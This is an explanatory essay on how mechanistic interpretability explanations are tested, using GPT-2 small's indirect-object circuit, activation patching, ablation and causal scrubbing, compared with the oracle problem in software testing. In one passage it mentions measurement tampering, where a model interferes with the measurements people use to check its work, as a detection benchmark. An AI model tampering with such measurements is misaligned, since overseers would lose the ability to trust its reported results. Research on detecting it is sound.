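# Deciding whether a mechanistic explanation has passed: the oracle problem in interpretability

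## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training sets a network's weights, often billions of them, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out, so researchers try to work it out afterwards. The result is a mechanistic explanation, which is a claim about which internal parts of a network compute some behaviour and what each part computes. A behaviour here is a measured property of the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs.

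Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but in a form that no person can follow. A good explanation replaces these facts with a simpler algorithm that is faithful to what the network does. But a "just-so" story with no connection to the model's inner workings can look much like a good explanation, so researchers test explanations by experiment, and someone then has to decide whether the results count as a pass.

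### The parts of a language model

The running example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Activations are the numbers the network computes in turning an input into an output. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

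GPT-2 small is a transformer, a model that keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the final state is the sum of the initial encoding and all the layers' outputs. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then transforms the information there and combines it according to those weights. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 heads in all, and "head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

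Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.49 gives a loss of about 0.71, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Researchers average this loss over many tokens.

### A task and its circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a sentence-completion task they call indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice and Mary, the indirect object, once. The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference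 of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Accuracy figures should be reported with the measure used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI is roughly 80%. This figure and the earlier one can both be right, since a model may give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still rank some third word above both.

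A short algorithm solves the task: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small implements this algorithm with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections.

| Group | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
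| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same job by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, read that record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
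| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

### Where, what, and on which inputs

An account like this makes three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between the steps of splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions.

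One claim is about location: these heads, and not the other 118, perform the task. The claim covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in all their main experiments. In early trials, the model could still do the task after they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but not after they removed all the MLP layers after the first. The task therefore also depends on MLP computation that nobody has explained.

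An explanation also makes claims about what each component does. The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name, then checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The description of a head's function can change even when the head remains part of the circuit. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover in the original account, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that such heads help the model hedge. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) still uses the published circuit but lists 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text.

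The remaining claim is about scope, and it is the easiest to overlook. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a few words to the prompts so that both names occur twice ("Mary was happy"). The three-step algorithm should now fail, because dropping the repeated names leaves none. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time. A circuit search on the new prompts found all the same heads, with some extra connections from the added words. The location claim therefore held on these prompts, but the algorithm as stated could not explain the model's performance.

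Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a valid mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities in the model, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. The IOI account meets all three requirements, so it is a useful test case.

### Patching and ablation

Watching outputs will not settle how a network works, because networks can reach the same answers by different means. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six solve IOI with 98.9% to 99.8% accuracy. The team looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied over from another prompt, reliably bring that prompt's answer with them. GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other models two. Under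 a stricter threshold even the models that differ only in seed disagree, some needing two heads and some three. (Three heads and 26 are not rival counts. He and colleagues ask for the fewest heads that carry the answer, while Wang and colleagues list every head that they believe takes part.)

The copying step is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). In the IOI example, we first run the model on a prompt with unrelated names, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and save its activations. We then run it on the Mary and John prompt and record the logit difference. Finally, we run the Mary and John prompt again, but replace the output of one head, say 9.9 at the last position, with the value saved from the Alice prompt, and let the later layers compute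 as usual. If the logit difference falls sharply, head 9.9 was carrying information that the answer depends on.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer version, path patching, which lets the change reach only a chosen destination and holds the other heads at their original values. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 this way sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then worked backwards to look for the heads that feed into these.

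The choice of second prompt determines which components the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so it misses any component that would act the same on both. Replacing all the names reveals every component that matters for the task. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John", reveals the components that track which name is the indirect object.

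A well-chosen pair of prompts can also test a claim about function. Wang and colleagues suspected that the four S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. They patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one or both signals. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed, so the model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal, and a simple sum of the two effects fits the results for all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the starting value.

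The direction of patching also matters. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a part is necessary, and putting original activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with a toy case of two heads, where restoring one head has no effect if the output needs both, and breaking one has no effect if either is enough. GPT-2 small has something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated.

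Disabling a part in this way is ablation, and there is more than one way to do it. Take head 9.9 again.

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. The residual stream loses the name that the head would have written, and also whatever the head writes on every prompt. Later layers may rely on that constant part, so some of the damage can have nothing to do with names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
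- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. The information that a name belongs here survives, and the information about which name does not. The reference set needs care. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the fact that some name is repeated, which is just what part of the circuit is supposed to detect, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template, to keep the grammar constant. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still follows this template-matched method.
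- Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on one other prompt. Later layers then receive definite but wrong information, as if the sentence had been about Alice and Bob. It is the same operation as patching from an altered prompt, and some researchers prefer it because the replacement is a value that the model really produces.

The score of a circuit can shift with the choice among these.

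An explanation can also name parts other than heads. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and so do many heads, so researchers have looked for more specific units. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activations at one place from a few active features. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up one direction per active feature to give an approximation ĥ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on total feature strength. A larger λ favours fewer active features. People or language models then label each feature by reading the text that activates it most. Researchers can patch and ablate features much as they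 do heads.

### Scoring a whole circuit

To test the circuit as a unit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it except the MLP layers and some other parts, then measured the average logit difference. F(C) is this average for the circuit C, and F(M) is the average for the full model M. They set three criteria.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so by this measure the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

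Completeness requires the circuit and the model to have similar scores after the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. This criterion is meant to detect missing redundant parts. If a model runs two identical routes side by side, an explanation that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful, but removing that route disables the circuit and leaves the model's score unchanged. There are too many sets K to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search that built K head by head to maximize the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

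Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there must be some set K of other circuit heads such that removing v after K changes the score substantially. Every head passed, if a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference counts as substantial.

So the strongest evidence for the circuit and the strongest evidence against it are both figures of 87%. Neither criterion sets a threshold for "small". Wang and colleagues also scored a circuit about half the size, with no backup or negative heads, and found its faithfulness comparable to that of the full one. A higher score is also not always better. On prompts where both names occur twice, Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit alone reached 128.5% of the model's logit difference. With a third "Mary", it reached 258.6%. The ablation caused these high scores by cutting off every word except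 the second "John" from the heads that detect repetition, which steered the circuit toward the right answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging such figures relative to circuit size, since recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. This helps rank circuits but doesn't establish what score an explanation needs to pass, and Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds in their own evaluation framework may lack theoretical grounding. The model's outputs are easy to check because every IOI prompt has a known right answer, but there is no known correct mechanism to check the explanation against. The missing 13% might be harmless detail, an undiscovered component or a sign that the whole account is wrong, so the 87% figure alone can't determine whether the explanation has passed.

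## The oracle problem in software testing and in interpretability

Software testers face a similar difficulty. After running a program on a test input, they need some way of telling whether the output is right. A test oracle is a procedure that does this. The term first appeared in Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978), according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues.

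Some programs have an easy oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of how testers use large language models to provide oracles, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, which anyone can look up. The oracle problem is that, for most programs, nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker described an extreme case, programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, we write a program to compute new digits of pi because we don't already know them.

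### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues gathered 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the tester's knowledge of the right answer comes from.

A specified oracle relies on a formal statement of what the program should do. One of the survey's examples uses a stack, a list in which items enter and leave at the same end. If the stack has room, adding an item and then removing it should leave the stack unchanged. A tester can run the two operations and compare the result with the rule. If they disagree, either the program or the rule contains an error.

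A derived oracle relies on other evidence, such as documentation or an older version of the program. If a developer rewrites a sorting function to make it faster, the old function can serve as the oracle for the new one, assuming the old one was right. Metamorphic relations, which state how the results of several runs must relate, also count as derived oracles. For example, a tester who doesn't know the correct values of e^0.3 and e^−0.3 can still check that the program's results for them multiply to 1.

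An implicit oracle relies on knowledge that applies to nearly every program, such as the fact that a crash is an error. A tester can feed random characters to a document viewer and check whether it crashes without knowing what it should display.

If none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. Someone testing a program that processes text, for example, must understand each input before deciding whether the output is right. In work described in the survey, Afshan and colleagues used a language model to make computer-generated test strings more readable, and people then judged them faster and more accurately.

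Specified oracles account for 317 of the publications, derived oracles for 245 and implicit oracles for 76. Only 56 address how to cope without an automated oracle. Yet most testers in industry have no formal specification to work from and must check results by hand.

### Independent versions with the same mistakes

Davis and Weyuker proposed a type of derived oracle for programs whose correct outputs nobody knows. Their pseudo-oracle is a second version of the program, written independently and perhaps in another programming language. If the two versions give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. N-version programming applies the idea to software in use by running several versions side by side and choosing an output by vote.

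Agreement between versions is weaker evidence than disagreement. Patel and Hierons's *A Mapping Study on Testing Non-testable Systems* discusses correlated failures, in which two versions contain faults that lead to the same wrong output, so comparing them doesn't reveal the faults. Using separate teams makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same ones.

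Patel and Hierons also describe coincidental correctness, where a program goes wrong internally but still produces an output that a correct program could have produced. Comparing outputs can't detect this, so the tester needs information about the program's internal steps. A mechanistic explanation can fail in much the same way, by predicting the result correctly while misdescribing the steps that lead to it.

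### Sound and complete oracles

Barr and colleagues define how an oracle can err by comparing it with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. D is the oracle that the tester actually has, and a is a test together with its result.

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), which means that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), which means that it accepts everything that is correct.

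An unsound oracle can produce a false pass, and an incomplete one can produce a false fail. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful.

The software-testing site DevelopSense gives a more practical example. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a tester can reject 4.2 as the cosine of 72 degrees without knowing the right value. Checking the range is complete, because no right answer falls outside it. It is also unsound, because 0.9 would pass even though the right value is about 0.31. The range check is therefore a partial oracle, which can rule out some wrong answers but can't confirm a right one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) likewise describes metamorphic relations as partial specifications that can reveal a bug even when the tester doesn't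 know the correct result.

Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 that can represent how likely a result is to be acceptable. The 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit instead compares two logit differences, and nobody has shown how to convert it into a probability that the explanation is true.

### The network as the specification

Some researchers have already compared evaluating explanations with testing software. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted an interpretability equivalent of property-based testing, in which a tester states a general property and a tool checks it automatically on many inputs. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) refer to the oracle problem by name in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, but they study feature attributions, which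 score how much each input (such as a wine's acidity) mattered to a prediction and don't describe an internal mechanism. Their tests check whether a model and its explanation are consistent, which they distinguish from whether the explanation is correct. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) applies metamorphic relations to language models' explanations of code repairs and calls this use underexplored.

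None of these works maps the terms of software testing to those of mechanistic interpretability one by one. The mapping below is an inference from Barr and colleagues' definitions, and the analysis based on it is also an argument rather than an established result.

*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) explains that in ordinary machine-learning testing, the model is under test and the data serve as the oracle. In interpretability, the explanation is under test and the network serves as the specification. A good explanation should predict the network's answers even when they are wrong. If GPT-2 small gives "John" where the right answer is "Mary", the explanation should predict "John".

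| Software testing | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Program under test | The explanation |
| Specification | The network |
| Test input | A prompt and an intervention, such as patching head 9.9 |
| Program's output | The result that follows from the explanation |
| Expected output | The result of running the network |
| Failed test | A wrong prediction |
| Correct program | An explanation that describes the mechanism |

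Researchers have a better oracle for any single prediction than most software testers do. They can run the network to find out what happens when head 9.9 receives a different activation. The network is what the explanation describes, whereas a written specification may be mistaken or out of date.

This oracle is only near-perfect, because someone has to translate a claim in words into a prediction in numbers. If head 9.9 copies the name, patching it should lower the logit difference, but the claim doesn't imply by how much, so the researcher has to choose how large a drop counts as support. Barr and colleagues list a similar obstacle for formal specifications, whose abstract results can be hard to compare with a program's concrete output.

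For some explanations, an oracle can settle every question in the test. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) checks a language model's answers about a decision problem against a model checker, a program that calculates the exact value of each available action. Testing a mechanistic explanation also requires determining whether the network uses the parts and steps that the explanation names, and no run of the network can settle that.

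Software testers can often ignore how a program works inside, because a program that gives the right output for every input meets an input-output specification. A mechanistic explanation could correctly predict a network's output for every prompt and still misdescribe how the network produces it. Interventions help because they test predictions about internal parts, but researchers still have to infer from a set of correct predictions that the explanation is true.

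### From correct predictions to a true explanation

The inference has the following form:

1. If the explanation is true, certain predictions hold.
2. The predictions hold.
3. Therefore, the explanation is true.

Step 3 doesn't follow. A false explanation may imply the same predictions, in which case both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent.

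Ibrahimzada, Tekinoglu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle*, describe a small program that should compute |x|(x + 2)(x − 2) but, because of a misplaced bracket, computes |x(x + 2)(x − 2)|. A tester reasons that a correct program would give the same output for x and −x, and tries 1 and −1. Both outputs are 3, so the test passes, although the correct output is −3 in both cases. The test cannot distinguish the faulty program from the correct one because both give the same output for x and −x.

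*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a similar problem for a mechanistic explanation. Its example is a hypothetical model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Activating one particular neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". In a toy dataset where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men, and no test on that dataset can tell which. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, but if it detects men, its role in choosing "el" is no sign of bias.

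Interventions can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which patching along a direction in the activations changes the model's answer as predicted. The direction combines a part that varies with the concept but has no connection to the output and a part that can affect the output but is normally dormant. The predicted change therefore does not show that the model represents the concept along this direction and uses it to produce the answer.

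As a simple example, let u and w be perpendicular directions of length 1. The concept's value, c, appears only along u, and only w affects the output. On ordinary prompts, the activation along w is zero. Patching along v = (u + w)/√2, using a prompt on which the concept has the value c′, adds (c′ − c)/2 to the activation along each of u and w. Because w is now active, the output changes by a route that the model didn't use before the intervention, so the prediction was right even though the explanation of the mechanism was wrong.

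The reverse inference is valid, because an explanation that implies a false prediction must itself be false. In practice, though, predictions usually depend on extra assumptions. For example, a researcher who had expected GPT-2 small to fail without its name movers might have rejected the claim that these heads copy names, when the real mistake was to assume that no backup heads would take over. Spieker and colleagues similarly warn that a violation in their own tests calls for further analysis but doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation method has failed.

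The original argument would be valid if we added the premise that no false explanation implies the same predictions. Software testers sometimes have a premise like this. Howden studied, among other things, cases where testing can formally prove a program correct. For example, suppose we know that a program computes a polynomial of degree two or less. Two different such polynomials can agree at no more than two points, so three correct outputs for different inputs prove that the program is right. Interpretability researchers have no comparable limit on the mechanisms that a large network might contain.

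A pass can still be good evidence without being proof. Its strength depends on the severity of the test, meaning how likely the explanation would have been to fail if it were false. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

Suppose a researcher thinks an explanation is 50% likely to be true, and a true explanation would pass the test 95% of the time. If a false one would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 51%. If a false one would pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%. Wang and colleagues' test of the S-inhibition heads was fairly severe by this standard. Many false accounts would imply that disabling those heads does some damage, but few would imply that reversing only the heads' position signal makes the model prefer "John".

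More tests don't always provide much more evidence. A thousand more sentences about male doctors would not help us decide which reading of the translation neuron is right, but one sentence about a male nurse could rule out a reading. Knight and Leveson's result suggests similar caution about independent replications. If two teams patch between the same pair of prompts, both will miss the same components, so their agreement isn't evidence that those components don't exist.

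Excluding the known rivals still leaves the ones that nobody has thought of. Redwood Research accepts this and treats interpretability as defeasible reasoning, in which a later argument can overturn one that people had good reason to accept. Researchers still have to stop testing at some point. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HYVE, an AI agent that proposes a role for a circuit component, writes down which results would support or refute it, and runs the experiment. HYVE tries another proposal if the evidence refutes the first, and moves on to the next component once the evidence supports one. This procedure can discard false explanations, but it doesn't require a search for rivals that would have passed the same test.

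### Full access to the network

One might object that an oracle problem requires something hidden, and nothing in an open network is hidden. Researchers can record every activation and rerun the network with any change they like. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this degree of access and control is impossible in biological systems. If doubt remains about an explanation, researchers can always run another experiment.

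The objection identifies a real difference from software. When a tester has no oracle for a program, the missing information is often outside the program, in what users want or in facts about the world. The facts that make a mechanistic explanation true or false are all available in the network, but there are too many to check, so their availability doesn't solve the oracle problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so on a single prompt a researcher could choose among 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) sets of heads to ablate, even without counting partial changes to a head's output.

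Unlimited computing power wouldn't solve the problem either, because researchers would still have to decide which interventions show how the network normally works. In Makelov and colleagues' example, every relevant number was available, but a researcher could still mistake a change through a dormant route for evidence about the route the network normally uses. Full access makes this error easy to investigate, but only after someone suspects it.

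### Explanations as useful models

A different objection is that explanations are useful models, like maps. A road map and a geological map of the same region can both be good, and neither is the only correct one. If explanations are like this, there may be no single right answer for an oracle to check against. Sharkey and colleagues leave room for this view by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

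Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, said in a later comment on the post that he doubted interpretability research could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and believed nobody had done so yet. He recommended judging techniques that use a model's internals by their performance on downstream tasks instead. One such task is detecting measurement tampering, where a model interferes with the measurements people use to check its work. Researchers can build test cases in which they know whether tampering took place, which gives them an ordinary oracle.

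This is a good answer for anyone who only wants a technique that works on such tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* notes that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when its mechanistic interpretation fails. Several explanations can also be correct at once. Describing the IOI circuit as seven groups of heads doesn't conflict with describing all 26 heads. But some explanations do conflict. The translation neuron can't respond only to doctors and also respond to all men, because some men aren't doctors.

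Usefulness also has an oracle problem. Sharkey and colleagues' definition includes predicting behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", but researchers can measure success only on the inputs they have tried. Lee and colleagues warn that an intervention to reduce gender bias may fail in contexts where gender and profession are no longer correlated, because the same feature may then have a different function. In such contexts, an explanation that had worked perfectly on the toy dataset would mislead the people relying on it, and they could not have predicted this from its earlier success.

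## Causal scrubbing and the percentage of loss recovered

To test the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues had to choose which heads to ablate and what to replace them with. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues instead derive the experiment from the explanation. If an explanation is right about what information a part of the network carries, we should be able to replace that part's activation with its activation on any other input that gives the same information, and the network should do just as well. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows and measures how much the loss rises.

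### An explanation as a pair of graphs

The method needs the explanation in a precise form. A computational graph is a diagram in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result from one calculation to the next. The behaviour to be explained is the average of some quantity over a dataset, usually the model's loss, so each input includes the correct label. A hypothesis then has three parts:

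- G is a graph of the model. It must give the same final value as the model on every input in the dataset, but the researcher chooses how finely to divide it. A node could be one attention head or half the network.
- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand.
- c is the correspondence, which pairs each node of I with a different node of G. Wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the paired nodes.

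The correspondence only pairs nodes in I with nodes in G, without specifying what an activation should look like when a feature is true or false. Any node or arrow in G without a counterpart in I is unimportant under the hypothesis.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. In G, nodes A, B and C each read the numbers, and node D combines their results into a prediction. In I, node A′ checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B′ checks whether the second is, and D′ checks whether at least one of these is true. The correspondence pairs A′ with A, B′ with B and D′ with D. Node C and the third number have no counterparts, so under this hypothesis they shouldn't matter.

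The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labelled "true". The first number is greater than 3 in both, so we can run the model on (5, 6, 7) but give it A's activation from (8, 0, 4). We can't do the same for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. We can do it for D, because each input has at least one number greater than 3. C can take its activation from any input in the dataset.

### Replacing activations from the output backwards

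Causal scrubbing combines these swaps in a single run, starting at the output and working back towards the input. With (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, it might go like this (the inputs other than the first two are made up for illustration):

1. Keep the label of the reference input, "true". For D, pick a random input on which D′ has the same value as on the reference input, say (8, 0, 4).
2. Rather than running D on (8, 0, 4), build up its incoming activations in the same way. For A, pick a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, say (9, 2, 1). For B, pick one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is, say (1, 3, 8). For C, pick any input, say (2, 7, 5).
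3. A should use only the first number, so give it the 9 and take the other two numbers from another random input. Likewise, give B the 3 as its second number and take its other two from a further random input.
4. Run D on the resulting activations of A, B and C, and compute the loss against the label "true".

D's prediction now depends on five different inputs, and the reference input supplies only the label. If the hypothesis is right, D still receives a "yes" from A and a "no" from B, so it should still predict "true". Averaging the loss over many reference inputs gives the scrubbed loss. Chan and colleagues consider the gap between the scrubbed loss and the model's ordinary loss a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, though they don't guarantee that every hypothesis with a small gap is good.

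When several unimportant nodes feed into the same node, their activations all come from one random input. Otherwise, the result would depend on whether an attention layer was drawn as a single node or one node per head.

More detailed hypotheses allow more swaps, which makes them easier to refute. At the other extreme, a hypothesis could treat the whole model as one node and claim only that its output encodes the right answer. We could then swap outputs only between inputs with the same label, which leaves the average loss unchanged. The hypothesis gets a perfect score but explains nothing about the mechanism. Chan and colleagues prefer specific explanations to vague ones, but their score doesn't reward specificity.

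### The case for resampling

All of these swaps are resampling ablations. Chan and colleagues chose them over zero and mean ablation because of how they interpret the claim that a component doesn't matter. They take it to mean that the component's output carries no task-relevant information about the current input. This is more plausible than saying that the model never uses the output, since replacing the output with enormous numbers would usually wreck the model. Resampling tests the claim directly because it keeps the usual range of activations and breaks only their connection to the current input.

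Zero and mean ablation do more than remove the information a module carries. The mean of many activations may be unlike any activation the model produces, and nothing in training determined how later layers should respond to it. Suppose a model that predicts a quantity gives larger answers whenever one module's output is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then increase the loss on data where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, and reduce the loss on data where it usually guesses too low. We can't infer what information the module carries from either result.

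Removing variation can also hide a module's role. Chan and colleagues imagine a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes it appear irrelevant, because the model uses M3 instead. If we replace M2's activation with one from another input, the model still relies on M2, and the loss rises.

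The disadvantage is that the model may make fully confident predictions from the wrong information, which greatly affects how to interpret the scores.

### Turning the loss into a percentage

A scrubbed loss of 0.5 could be excellent for one task and terrible for another, so Chan and colleagues rescale it:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − randomised loss) / (model loss − randomised loss)

Chan and colleagues express the loss recovered as a percentage. The randomised loss is the loss after shuffling the labels, so that each model output is compared with the label of a random input. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if scrubbing raises it to the randomised loss. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and describe it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses, so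 a score of 72% doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains 72% of the mechanism.

"Causal Scrubbing" uses shuffled labels as its baseline because they correspond to the hypothesis that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. On the resulting scale, 0% represents the hypothesis that nothing in the input matters, and 100% the hypothesis that everything does.

### A model that checks parentheses

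One of their two case studies is a small transformer with three layers of two heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, where balanced means every opening parenthesis has a closing partner. On randomly generated strings, it is 99.99% accurate and has a loss of 0.0003.

The team had already studied this model and thought it made two checks. One is that the string contains equally many opening and closing parentheses. The other is that, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second at its very last character. Chan and colleagues turned their account into claims of increasing detail:

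- Claim 1: only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 convey whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and head 2.1 conveys whether the right-to-left check succeeds.
- Claim 2: heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses and writes it along a particular direction in the residual stream.
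- Claim 3: head 2.1 combines separate results of the right-to-left check from every position in the string.

| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |

The randomised loss was 4.30, so the last score is (1.22 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30), or about 72%. Redwood Research expected the scores to fall as the claims became more specific, because testing the full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Redwood concluded that the account was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

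Some errors barely affected the score. In an early version of claim 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal counts, and this version recovered 88%. Adding the condition about the opening parenthesis raised the score to 93%. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody could have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The two features agree on most strings, so a swap that preserves the wrong one usually preserves the right one too. When the team tested claim 2, they also replaced head 0.0's output on the relevant paths with its output on a random input. This recovered 84%, so leaving out the head that supposedly does the counting lowered the score by only about four percentage points.

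The score can even rise for a bad reason. A first version of claim 3 recovered 77% of the loss. Chan and colleagues raised this to 84% by describing more accurately how head 0.0 spreads its attention. Separately, they made the first version more specific by splitting head 2.1's input at each position into several terms, and then drew these terms from different strings. This also scored 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. Some strings that pass the check at a given position still carry a faint signal there that the string is unbalanced, and mixing terms from several strings washed it out. Chan and colleagues don't consider this second improvement legitimate. The two hypotheses had losses of 0.68 and 0.69, so the score alone could not be used to distinguish a better description of the model from an artefact of the sampling.

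### Losing to a constant guess

The scores look less impressive next to a very simple alternative. About 26% of the strings are balanced. Imagine a program that ignores its input and always reports a 26% chance that the string is balanced. Its loss would be

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

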